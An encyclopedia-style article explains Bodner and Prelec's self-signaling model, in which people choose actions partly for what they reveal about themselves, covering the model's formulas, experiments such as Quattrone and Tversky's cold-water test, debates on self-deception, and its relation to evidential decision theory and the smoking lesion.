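# Bodner and Prelec's self-signaling model: choosing actions for what they reveal about oneself

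## Outcome utility, diagnostic utility and what an action reveals

Self-signaling is choosing an action partly to get good news about oneself, even though the action does not cause what it reveals. A person may give to a beggar partly to learn that they are generous, or finish a run in bad heat partly to learn that they have willpower. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, developed a formal model of this idea in behavioral economics in the 1990s. They added a second kind of value, diagnostic utility, to the ordinary value of an action's consequences, and worked out how much people can learn from an action once they know why they chose it. The model uses the theory of signaling games, in which one party's move reveals private information to another. Its psychology draws heavily on Daryl Bem's 1972 self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own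 attitudes by watching what they do.

### The Calvinist and his good works

The standard example comes from Calvinism. Calvin taught that God had chosen once and for all whom to save and whom to condemn, regardless of human merit, so nothing believers did could change their fate. Yet Calvin's Geneva regulated even dress and haircuts. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, asks what incentive for virtue the doctrine could have left, and takes his answer from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber (1905) argued that good works could not earn salvation but were indispensable as a sign of it, a means "not of purchasing salvation, but of getting rid of the fear of damnation".

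Most good conduct both causes something and reveals something. A jog makes the runner slightly fitter and also shows that the runner is the sort of person who jogs. In Calvinist doctrine, conduct has no effect on whether a person has a place in heaven, but an idle afternoon can still make a believer less confident that he has one. Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, noticed that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, decision theory's standard puzzle about a choice that indicates a prize without producing it.

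How much an action reveals about a person need not be proportional to its consequences. Prelec and Bodner (2003) point out in *Self-signaling and self-control* that someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had emptied it. An action must be freely chosen to be revealing. Prelec notes that a smoker who is trying to quit loses faith in her prospects if she gives in to a cigarette, but not if someone makes her smoke it at gunpoint.

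The model began as a co-authored chapter of Bodner (1996), *Self-knowledge and the diagnostic value of one's actions*, a doctoral dissertation that Prelec supervised. MIT's catalogue dates the dissertation to 1996, though Bodner and Prelec usually cite it as 1995. A working paper followed in 1997, and a later draft included the phrase "neo-Calvinist model of everyday decision making" in its title. The main published statement is a chapter in *The Psychology of Economic Decisions*, edited by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in 2003. A companion chapter on self-control dates from the same year. Both chapters start from a premise that Loewenstein (2019) describes in *George Loewenstein Recommends "Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making"*: people often lack information about themselves, so they may judge themselves as they judge others, by their actions.

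### The model

The person does not know their own disposition, written θ, which could be generosity, willpower, a weakness for drink or the state of their heart. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the characteristic must matter to the person, be out of reach of introspection, and be something that actions can reveal. The person's self-image, f(θ), is the set of probabilities they assign to having each possible disposition.

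The model uses two utility functions. Outcome utility, u(x,θ), is what outcome x is worth to someone with disposition θ when they had no choice about it. Prelec and Bodner's example is a tax that goes to charity, which leaves a generous taxpayer feeling better than a selfish one although neither chose it. Meta-utility, V(θ), is how good or bad it would be for the person to learn their θ for certain, say from an infallible psychological test.

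When the person chooses x, the self-image moves from f(θ) to f(θ|x), the probabilities they hold after seeing themselves do x. The total utility of the choice is then

U(x,θ) = u(x,θ) + λ Σ f(θ|x) V(θ)

The θ in the first term is the person's actual disposition, while the sum runs over all the dispositions they might have. Diagnostic utility is strictly the change in the value of the self-image, so one should subtract its value before the choice, Σ f(θ)V(θ). Bodner and Prelec often omit this term because it is the same whatever the person does and so cannot affect the decision. The weight λ measures how much the person cares about what the action reveals about them. Of the two 2003 chapters, only the one on self-control includes λ explicitly; the main chapter adds the two utilities unweighted, which amounts to λ = 1. With λ = 0, only outcome utility remains, as in ordinary economics.

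The first term depends on θ, even though people cannot find out their own θ. Prelec and Bodner explain that the "gut" knows θ "but the conscious mind does not". For example, nobody can work out their tolerance for icy water by imagining the experience, but that tolerance helps determine when they pull their hand out. The model depends on this assumption. If people instead valued each outcome by averaging u over their self-image, two people with the same self-image and different dispositions would always choose alike, and no choice could reveal anything about their dispositions.

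*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) also describes people learning about themselves from their actions, but its account depends on forgetting. A person acts on what they know of their motives, later loses access to that knowledge, and can then infer their motives only from the act they remember. With perfect recall, they would learn nothing new from the act. In Bodner and Prelec's model, the person lacks this knowledge even while choosing, so the model suits cases where they feel relief or shame at once.

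### Caring about a trait, or about where it leads

V can represent two concerns. Prelec and Bodner call self-signaling intrinsic when the person cares about the trait itself, such as having a good heart or really loving their spouse. They call it instrumental when the person cares only about the trait's consequences, as when someone wants evidence that they have perseverance because it leads to career success.

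Prelec and Bodner illustrate what an action reveals with two men, Tom and Harry, who each have the chance of a casual sexual encounter. The temptation each man feels is the sum of a lasting appetite and the chemistry of the occasion. Both quantities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither man can tell how much each contributes. Each man gives in when the total passes some threshold. Tom dislikes the thought of having the appetite, while Harry doesn't mind having it but would like such episodes to be rare.

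Tom's best estimate of his appetite starts at 0.5. If the threshold is 1, he is equally likely to give in or abstain, and the estimate falls to 0.33 if he abstains and rises to 0.67 if he gives in. If the threshold is 1.5, the chance that he abstains is seven in eight. Abstaining then lowers the estimate only to 0.45, because it was expected, and giving in raises it to 0.83. Whichever he does, Tom ends up with a worse opinion of his character than under the laxer threshold of 1. Prelec and Bodner write that "positive expectations about behavior depress the interpretations about dispositions."

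The stricter threshold is better news for Harry whether he abstains or gives in. His forecast of how often he will give in on similar occasions drops from 33% to about 10% if he abstains now, and from 67% to 33% if he gives in. A lapse may be evidence that his appetite is strong, but he can still expect to lapse rarely.

### Good news that one has arranged for oneself

An action may be poor evidence about a person who chose it for what it reveals. If someone gives to charity in order to feel generous, the gift seems to show only a wish to feel generous, which selfish people can have too. Prelec and Bodner trace this difficulty to Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, and to *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a collection that Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden edited in the same year. The Puritans had faced it much earlier. In the doctrine that Weber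 describes, works are "only the means of knowing one's state of grace", and they serve that purpose only when the believer performs them solely for the glory of God, so a good deed done for reassurance would not provide it.

Bodner and Prelec deal with the paradox by explicitly modeling how a person interprets their own action, f(θ|x). They allow three kinds of interpretation.

With an exogenous interpretation, people take the meaning of an act from an outside source. For example, they accept from a doctor, a preacher or common lore that a drink before noon is a sign of a drinking problem. Subjects in Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment likewise learned from a lecture what their tolerance for cold implied about their hearts.

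Under a face-value interpretation, a person infers what an action means from their preferences over outcomes, without accounting for their wish for good news. After doing x, they conclude that they must be someone for whom x has the best consequences. Formally, f(θ|x) can be positive only if u(x,θ) ≥ u(y,θ) for every alternative y.

A true interpretation replaces u with total utility U in that condition. Choosing x then shows that x was best for the person overall, taking into account how x would affect their view of themselves. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a 25-cent donation. If it proved altruism, even someone with no concern for the poor would find it worth making for the proof alone, so it cannot prove altruism.

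The condition is circular because U already contains f(θ|x), which the condition is supposed to determine. An equilibrium resolves this by requiring choices and the inferences drawn from them to be consistent with each other. An action reveals a person's disposition in a separating equilibrium, where people with different dispositions act differently, but reveals nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where everyone acts alike.

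Under pooling, everybody gives, so a refusal has probability zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, therefore cannot determine what a refusal would reveal. Prelec adopts a plausibility rule from work on signaling games by In-Koo Cho and Joel Sobel (1990), which attributes the unexpected act to whichever disposition would lose least by it.

### A donation in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reading. A person is either an altruist or a non-altruist. Giving to a charity has an outcome utility of +1 for an altruist and −1 for a non-altruist, and not giving has an outcome utility of 0 for both. Learning that one is an altruist is worth 3, learning that one is not is worth 0, and λ = 1. Without a diagnostic motive, altruists would give and non-altruists would not.

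Suppose people read their actions at face value. Only altruists gain directly from giving, so anyone who gives infers that he is an altruist. A non-altruist gets −1 in outcome utility and 3 in diagnostic utility from giving, for a total of 2, and 0 from refusing. He therefore gives and wrongly believes he is an altruist, whatever he thought of himself beforehand.

Now suppose people read their actions truly and start out thinking it 50% likely that they are altruists. If both types give, a gift is no evidence of either type, so the self-image stays at 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Leaving aside the effect of a refusal on the self-image, the non-altruist would lose 0.5 by refusing and the altruist 2.5. The plausibility rule therefore attributes a refusal to the non-altruist, which makes its diagnostic value 0. The non-altruist gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 by giving and 0 by refusing, so he gives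 even though he knows the gift is no evidence that he is an altruist.

He gives because refusing would bring bad news worth 1.5, even though giving brings no good news relative to where he started. He gives up 1 to avoid losing 1.5, and would have been better off if nobody had asked him. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the same problem with a doctoral student who has little to show for years of work. Saying she will finish on schedule may reassure nobody, including herself, but saying she won't would be entirely believable, so she has to keep saying she will. Prelec also finds this asymmetry in Calvinism, where a virtuous life does not guarantee salvation but a dissolute one proves damnation.

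Without the plausibility rule, the numbers in this example would also allow a pattern in which nobody gives, because people would take any gift as proof that the giver was not an altruist. The altruist would then get 1.5 by refusing and only 1 by giving. The rule excludes this reading because altruists have the least to lose by an unexpected gift.

When the initial self-image is lowered to 0.2, some non-altruists stop giving. If everyone gave, keeping that self-image would be worth 0.6, less than the 1 that a non-altruist loses by giving. But if all the non-altruists stopped, a gift would prove altruism, and each of them would do better by giving. In the stable pattern, non-altruists give half the time. Among 100 people, 20 altruists and 40 of the 80 non-altruists give, so a gift raises the self-image to 20/60, or one third. That is worth exactly 1, so non-altruists are indifferent between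 giving and refusing.

A non-altruist with a self-image of 0.2 gives half the time, while one with a self-image of 0.5 always gives, although he enjoys giving no more. The better self-image improves conduct without changing the disposition, an effect Bodner and Prelec call a moral placebo. It occurs because a person who thinks well of himself has more to lose by refusing. In this example, the effect stops at a self-image of one third, above which everyone gives anyway, and it does not arise at all under face-value readings.

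Flattery may not work this way on real people. Bénabou and Henkel also count moral licensing among the effects of self-image: people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. A boost to self-image could therefore make people behave better or worse.

### Ignorant of one's traits, informed about one's motives

The main objection to the true version, which Prelec and Bodner raise themselves, is that it assumes people don't know their own dispositions but see their own motives clearly. The non-altruist in the example cannot tell whether he is generous, yet he knows exactly how much his wish to think himself generous has influenced his giving. People readily discount others' good deeds when they suspect an ulterior motive, but it is much less clear that they judge their own as strictly.

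Mijović-Prelec and Prelec picture the mind as an actor, who chooses with access to the hidden motives, and an interpreter, who sees only the choice and grades it. The interpreter needs to know how someone of each disposition would behave, but can know this without knowing which disposition the actor has. The interpreter would still have to solve for the equilibrium, and Prelec concedes that it is unreasonable to expect a respondent to compute one.

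Prelec and Bodner mostly concede the point. They distinguish four cases, according to whether a diagnostic motive is present and whether the person allows for one. The results for the donation example, with an initial self-image of 0.5, are as follows.

| | No diagnostic motive (λ = 0) | Diagnostic motive (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Action read at face value** | Only altruists give, and everyone's new self-image is correct | Everyone gives and believes themselves an altruist |
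| **Action discounted for the motive** | Only altruists give; they stay at 0.5, and those who refuse drop to 0 | Everyone gives and stays at 0.5 |

Bodner and Prelec call the bottom left cell paranoid self-scrutiny, in which an honest altruist suspects himself of a motive he does not have. They doubt that it describes anyone, except perhaps people with certain psychoses. Of the two right-hand cells, they suggest that the top one may well be closer to psychological fact, because people rate themselves too highly. Face-value readings produce these inflated self-assessments without any direct self-deception, whereas under true readings the good and bad revisions cancel out, so a self-image cannot improve on average.

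This is suggestive at best, since inflated self-assessments may have other causes. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec mention work showing that even rational inference can sometimes lead most people to rate themselves above average. In 2011, Prelec still thought the face-value interpretation might be the more realistic description, and kept the true interpretation for advising people on how they ought to read their decisions. The more recent evidence that Bénabou and Henkel survey supports "at least partial" naivety about self-deception. People who remember flattering test results better than unflattering ones come to think more highly of their own ability. Neither version of the model exactly describes someone who is only partly naive, and so discounts some of the motive but misses the rest.

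## Experiments on actions that are signs but not causes

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that people act to get good news about themselves, because a donor, for example, may just want the charity to have the money. Psychologists have therefore looked for situations in which an action is a sign of something the person cares about but clearly cannot affect it.

### The cold-water test

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, reported an experiment that Prelec and Bodner regard as both defining self-signaling and demonstrating that it exists. At a medical facility, 38 undergraduates each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. The experimenters then told them that some people are born with a heart condition that brings more illness and an earlier death. They told half the students that exercise makes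 people with healthy hearts more tolerant of cold, and the other half that it makes them less tolerant. Everyone then pedaled an exercise bicycle for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart. Numbness or practice cannot explain this, since either would have changed both groups' tolerance in the same direction.

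Most of the students denied having tried to change their result. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that a significant minority admitted it afterwards, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. This resembles the difference between face-value and true interpretations, because the students who denied trying could take their result as good news, while those who admitted it realized they could not. But the pessimism may have come first, since a student who already feared having a bad heart had less reason to defend the result.

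The experimenters also learned each result, so some students may have wanted to please them or look healthy to them. Prelec and Bodner accept that an audience would strengthen many such motives. They claim only that some pleasure or pain remains when nobody is watching, which the cold-water test can't confirm or rule out because the experimenters were an audience.

### Voters and boxes

Voting raises a similar question. One vote almost never decides a major election, yet people take some trouble to cast it. Prelec and Bodner doubt that people vote for the ceremony, since few would wait hours at a polling booth they knew was broken.

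In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about who decides an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a page of graduate students' reading notes, describes the set-up. Each student imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independent voters. Some read that the independents would decide the result, because both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

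Under either theory, a student who votes adds exactly one vote to Party A's total. But a supporter who decides to vote also has some reason to expect similar people to do the same. Suppose this raises her estimate of Party A's turnout by one percentage point, or 40,000 votes. That is good news about the result if turnout decides the election, but not if the independents decide it, because the other party's turnout will match Party A's.

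Students who had read the turnout theory were more likely to say they would vote. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think that their decision would affect whether other supporters voted. That makes the experiment weaker evidence for self-signaling, because people who believe this have mistaken a sign for a cause and so have an ordinary causal reason to vote. Prelec and Bodner call this kind of self-signaling "magical" and set it aside. The same confusion is less likely in the cold-water test, where students would have had to believe that holding an arm in cold water could change the heart they were born with. Another objection on Wikisum is that the election was imaginary, and students might behave differently in a real one.

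In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes, one holding a small sum and the other either a large sum or nothing. They may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has already put the large sum in the second box if it forecast that they would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The setup makes explicit that the choice comes too late to change what is in the boxes. Taking both therefore always yields the small sum extra, but taking only the second is a sign that the large sum is there.

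In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave students a version of Newcomb's problem with $20 in the first box and $250 or nothing in the second. The predictor was a computer program that had supposedly analyzed the students' earlier choices and had a good record. About 65% took only the second box, giving up a certain $20. Whether or not that was rational, it suggests that a sign can guide a choice even when people know the outcome is already fixed. The result is little evidence about self-image, because the choice was a sign of the $250 and not of the chooser's character.

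### Cheap pledges and virtuous groceries

Bodner studied charitable pledges in her dissertation, and Prelec and Bodner report that people adjusted their pledges in the direction that reflected well on themselves. Pledges are useful for testing the model because they may never have to be paid. Someone who promises half of any future lottery jackpot to charity gives up very little, yet may feel as generous as if they had given the money away.

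If the gift in the previous section's donation example is replaced by a pledge with only a one-in-ten chance of falling due, the model's outcome utilities of giving shrink to +0.1 for an altruist and −0.1 for a non-altruist. At face value, only an altruist would still want to make the pledge, so pledging gives a person the same good news about themselves as giving, at a tenth of the expected cost.

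Under a true interpretation, the pledge is too easy to make to be good news. With an initial self-image of 0.2, only half the non-altruists made the outright gift, so the gift was still somewhat good news. All of them would make the pledge, because they lose only 0.1 by pledging and keeping that self-image is worth 0.6 to them. Since everyone pledges, a pledge reveals nothing, and the self-image stays at 0.2.

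Both versions of the model therefore predict that many people will pledge when it takes little sacrifice, but that only people who read their actions at face value will think better of themselves afterwards. An experimenter could tell the versions apart by measuring self-image before and after the pledge. The small sacrifice would not by itself explain the extra pledges, because a non-altruist with no diagnostic motive would still lose slightly by pledging and would refuse. The pledges would have to be private, because a wish to impress other people would produce the same pattern.

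Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe an unpublished 2007 shopping study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch. It included virtuous goods, such as apples and organic pasta, and vices, such as cookies and steak. Choosing an apple is evidence of self-control if the alternative was a cookie, but not if it was another apple. If people value that evidence, they should pay relatively more for a virtuous good when vices are also on offer. Dhar and Wertenbroch found that they did. People also paid relatively more for a vice when all the alternatives were vices, so that buying it was not evidence of poor self-control.

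People who self-handicap make an action less revealing about themselves. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a student who sleeps too little before an exam. A bad grade is then weak evidence of the student's ability, and a good grade is more flattering than it would otherwise be.

### Whether the students knew what they were doing

Quattrone and Tversky argued from the denials in the cold-water test that many students believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. Such a state would meet the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim's strict definition of self-deception, in which a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once and has a motive for remaining unaware of one.

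The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) thinks the hidden belief is unnecessary. In *Real Self-Deception*, he grants that many of the students tried to shift their tolerance because they wanted a good diagnosis. But he argues that wanting a healthy heart, and believing that a shift would be evidence of one, is enough to explain what they did. He compares them to a woman who enrolls in law school because she longs for her parents' love, while sincerely believing she only wants to be a lawyer. She need not also know her real reason at some deeper level.

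Mele can also explain the denials. Most people believe they cannot voluntarily control their pain threshold, so they can easily conclude that a change in their tolerance was not deliberate. The wish for good news may have made that belief more prominent and drawn attention away from the pain of holding out.

He treats this as one case of a common kind of bias. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, 75 women and 86 men read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. The men showed no such pattern. The women may have searched harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. Either way, they could have reached a comforting belief without intending to deceive themselves.

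Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that Kunda's readers slanted their interpretation of existing evidence, whereas the cold-water students manufactured the evidence. Whatever part of the mind was trying to shift the students' tolerance must have registered both the natural level and the shifted one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec add that a bias always gives people the belief they want, so a theory of bias cannot account for failed self-deception, such as that of the students who admitted trying to influence the test.

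Neither point clearly refutes Mele. He separates the motive for shifting from the motive for denying the shift, so he can say that the admitters had the first without being swayed by the second. People can also register a difference without having a belief about it. Mele makes this argument against Gur and Sackeim's own experiment, in which people who failed to recognize recordings of their own voice still showed the skin responses that usually go with recognition. The body may react to a voice before the person has any belief about whose it is.

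Mele ends by challenging readers to produce a convincing case of someone holding two contradictory beliefs. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a stroke patient who seemed unaware of everything on his left. When asked whether a target was present, he took a long time to say no if there was none, but said no very quickly if there was one on his left. He had apparently noticed it and knew there was no point in searching elsewhere. Unlike a skin response, the length of a search is under voluntary control. This is better evidence than the voice recordings, although it concerns one patient with brain damage and not ordinary self-deception.

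Philosophers still disagree about whether self-deception is intentional (*Self-Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006, revised 2023). Bodner and Prelec's model does not depend on the answer, because Mele too accepts that the wish for good news influenced what the students did.

### Guesses about Korean characters

The students in the cold-water test endured only discomfort to get good news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed an experiment in which getting good news cost money. They showed 100 Korean characters, one at a time, to 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean, and asked whether each character looked more male or more female. An answer was correct if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and they received no feedback.

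The students then saw the same characters again in a different order, but had to guess whether each one would be male or female before seeing it. After seeing it, they classified it again. Correct guesses and correct classifications earned two cents each. The guesses were pure chance, so a student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character had to either admit a wrong guess or decide that the character looked male after all.

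The top three students also received a $40 bonus. In one group it went to those with the most accurate classifications, and in the other to those with the most accurate guesses. Calling a female-looking character male makes the student feel closer to the bonus, at the risk of losing two cents, but does not make the earlier guess more accurate.

The model predicts when a student who has guessed "male" will confirm the guess. Let θ_M and θ_F be the probabilities that her gut assigns to the character being male or female, let *c* be the value to her of a correct classification, and let *a* be the value of a correct guess. She answers "male" if

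c(θ_M − θ_F) + λa[E(θ_M | "male") − E(θ_M | "female")] > 0

The first term is the ordinary reward for saying what she thinks. The second is the good news about her guess that she gets from hearing herself answer "male" instead of "female". A higher *a* should therefore produce more confirmations, and a higher *c* should produce fewer.

She may confirm a guess even when she knows that the confirmation is not evidence for it. Suppose her gut is certain that the character is female, so the first term is −c. If she always confirms her guesses, she learns nothing from a confirmation and the odds stay at 50–50, but a contradiction would prove the guess wrong. The second term is then 0.5λa, and she confirms whenever λ is greater than 2c/a.

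Comparing each student's two classifications with the guess made in between gives four patterns. The results show how often each occurred.

| Pattern | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifications match the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Student switches to agree with the guess ("self-deceptive") | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Student switches to disagree with the guess ("inconsistent") | 11.7% | 8.6% |
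| Student keeps the first classification and admits a wrong guess ("honest") | 27.8% | 24.3% |

People sometimes change their minds about an ambiguous shape for no particular reason, so the inconsistent switches serve as a baseline. Self-deceptive switches exceeded this baseline by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifications and by 14.8 points when it was for guesses. Analyzed individually, 53% of students in the classification-bonus group and 73% in the guess-bonus group showed a statistically significant bias toward confirming their guesses.

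The bias made students less accurate. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2%, but fell to 62.8% in the second, about the same as everyone else.

Confirming a guess raised confidence most among the 20 moderately biased students, who confirmed 63% of their guesses. The most biased students confirmed 76% and gained no confidence from it, though they lost some when they contradicted a guess. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people can overlook a success rate slightly above half, but that being right three times out of four at pure guesswork is too unlikely to believe. On this reading, the moderate group took their answers at face value, and the most biased group were mainly avoiding bad news. But nobody measured awareness directly, and the three groups' average confidence ratings did not differ significantly.

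A wish to please the experimenters is a less likely explanation here than in the cold-water test, because the experimenters paid for accuracy and had not told the students that any answer would reflect well on them. Simple repetition is harder to rule out. A student who has just pressed the key for "male" may tend to press it again, especially when the larger prize does not depend on the second answer. Repetition would fit the finding that the most biased students confirmed their guesses unusually fast, but it would not explain why moderately biased students felt more confident after confirming a guess, or why the most biased had started out as the most accurate.

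### Treating a choice as an intervention

A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but not if the patient has held the thermometer against a lamp. In causal reasoning, reading the thermometer is an observation, while heating it is an intervention, which breaks the link between the sign and what it normally indicates. The students in the cold-water experiment intervened on their own tolerance, then treated the result as if they had only observed it.

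*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) proposed that people can deceive themselves through their actions only when the situation lets them overlook their own part in producing those actions. In four experiments, participants heard that speed at tracking dots indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence, then tracked dots as quickly as they could. They deceived themselves when the feedback used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. Whether the feedback was more or less diagnostic made no difference. These results are a problem for Bodner and Prelec's model, because its equation includes what an action reveals but has no term for how easily a person can overlook their own part in producing it.

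In 2014, the same three researchers argued that people also protect the good news by denying effort, because admitting that they tried hard to get a result would mean admitting that they intervened. The denials in the cold-water test fit this account.

People seem to reason well about interventions when the causal structure is clear. Hagmayer and Sloman reported in 2009 that people's advice depends on why an action is associated with a good outcome. In one scenario, men who help with the housework tend to be healthier. People were much more willing to recommend housework for the sake of health when they were told that it provides exercise than when they were told that men who care about equality also care about their health. In the second case, housework is a sign of good health but doesn't cause it, and most people saw no point in recommending it.

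This result is evidence against a general habit of choosing actions for what they indicate. It is weaker evidence against self-signaling, because people giving advice have no self-image at stake and the scenario stated the causes outright. The choices of Shafir and Tversky's students are harder to reconcile with this result. The students also knew how the boxes had been filled, and the choice was not vague, yet most of them took one box.

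In *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games*, Cashman and Prelec studied apparently irrational choices in live multiplayer games. They suggest that such choices reflect self-signaling combined with a limit on whether people draw inferences forward or backward in time. If so, how willing people are to treat a choice as a sign of an event may depend on when the event occurs.

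## Self-signaling, evidential decision theory and the smoking lesion

The students who took only one of Newcomb's boxes gave up a guaranteed $20 for a sign that a larger sum was already theirs. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether such a choice is rational. In a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute as being about whether a rational person chooses an action for its good effects or for the good news it brings. In Bodner and Prelec's model, people care about both an action's effects and the news it gives them about themselves.

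### Two ways of calculating expected utility

Causal and evidential decision theory both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Let s be a fact that the person cannot influence, such as which genes they were born with. Let D(a,s) be the value of doing a when s holds, including everything that a then causes. Evidential expected utility is

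EEU(a) = Σ P(s|a) D(a,s)

where P(s|a) is the probability of s given that the person does a. Causal expected utility is

CEU(a) = Σ P(s) D(a,s)

Causal decision theory uses the plain probability of s, because doing a cannot change s. The causal and evidential formulas agree whenever the act provides no evidence about s. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed (2021) sums up the evidential rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

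### The smoking lesion in numbers

According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to the news that smokers get more cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use the companies' story as a thought experiment called the smoking lesion. In it, an inborn lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless.

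Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. The lesion always brings cancer, and nobody without it gets cancer. The probability of having the lesion is 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who abstains. (These are Schwarz's numbers multiplied by ten.) The evidential scores are

EEU(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

EEU(abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

so an evidential theorist should abstain, just as if smoking caused the cancer. For a causal theorist who thinks the chance of a lesion is p, smoking scores 10 − 100p and abstaining −100p. Smoking is better by 10 whatever p is. Opinion on Newcomb's problem is split, but Schwarz writes in a blog post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice here.

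In Bodner and Prelec's model, smoking has an outcome utility of 10 and abstaining 0. Cancer doesn't affect the comparison because a person's choice doesn't change whether she gets it. Learning that she has the lesion is worth −100 to her, and learning that she doesn't is worth 0. If she takes the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 from her doctor, her total utility is 10 − 80λ for smoking and −20λ for abstaining, where λ is the weight she gives to news about herself. She abstains when λ is greater than 1/6. At λ = 1 the totals are −70 and −20, the same as the evidential scores.

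### What happens when everyone fears the news

The scores match, but they measure different things. Evidential theory, as Ahmed presents it, is about what people should do, while the model predicts what they will do. The −100 is the badness of having cancer in the evidential calculation, but the badness of finding out in the model. The model counts the badness of finding out separately from the consequences of smoking, and it could be larger or smaller than the badness of the disease.

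The probabilities also change once people interpret their actions truly, allowing for their own wish for good news. Imagine 100 people, 50 of them with the lesion. Forty of those with the lesion and 10 of those without it like smoking. Smoking is worth 10 to people who like it and −10 to everyone else, but nobody can tell by introspection whether they like it. If nobody cares about news, the 50 people who like smoking will smoke. Forty of the 50 smokers and 10 of the 50 abstainers then have the lesion, which gives the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

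Now suppose everyone cares about the news, with λ = 1/4. If the probabilities did not change, all 100 would abstain. But then half the abstainers would have the lesion, so abstaining would total −12.5, while smoking would total 10 − 20 = −10 for a person with the liking, who would therefore do better to smoke. In the stable pattern, half the people with the liking abstain. That makes 75 abstainers, of whom 30 have the lesion, so the probability of a lesion given abstaining is 0.4. Smoking and abstaining then both total −10 for a person with the liking.

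When people abstain because they fear bad news, abstaining therefore becomes weaker evidence that they don't have the lesion. Once λ is above 1/3, everyone abstains, so nobody learns anything from abstaining. People who like smoking give up a pleasure worth 10 and still put their chance of having the lesion at 50%. They abstain because smoking would raise that estimate to 80%.

Evidential decision theory uses whatever P(s|a) the person believes, whereas the self-signaling model derives the P(s|a) she ought to believe from how people like her choose. An evidential theorist who knew how those people chose would revise her probabilities too.

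### The tickle defense

Some evidential theorists deny that their theory recommends abstaining. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that a person usually has the relevant evidence before she acts. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them like smoking, she can feel that liking, as she might feel a tickle. In the example above, a person who feels it knows that her chance of a lesion is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. Smoking then scores −70 and abstaining −80, so evidential theory also favors smoking.

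Huttegger (2023) sets out the general argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows these, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. In Jeffrey's version, people act on the beliefs and desires they have when they finish deliberating, and by then they have already taken into account any evidence the act could provide.

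But the lesion might not work through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which it also affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed replies that such a person can only choose whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this reply but doubts that people always know their own desires. Decision theory requires people's choices to fit their beliefs and desires, and people can meet that requirement without knowing what those are.

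Ahmed answers that a person would discover her desire while deliberating, as she became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz points out that if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news, and that if she is certain, she has already decided. In the 1980s, Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty, which is that deliberation may not bring the two theories into agreement even if people do know their own minds. Huttegger has since described forms of deliberation that bring them into agreement more often. In his models, the theories still conflict only when people expect not to be fully effective as agents.

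Bodner and Prelec's model rules out the tickle defense by assuming that θ influences the choice but cannot be known through introspection. This assumption is more plausible for the students in the cold-water test, who had no feeling that indicated the condition of their hearts, than for smokers, most of whom know what a craving feels like. But the defense works only if the feeling gives a person all the information that the act would. In Prelec and Bodner's example, Tom and Harry do not know how strong their temptation is until they have given in or resisted, so they still learn something from the act.

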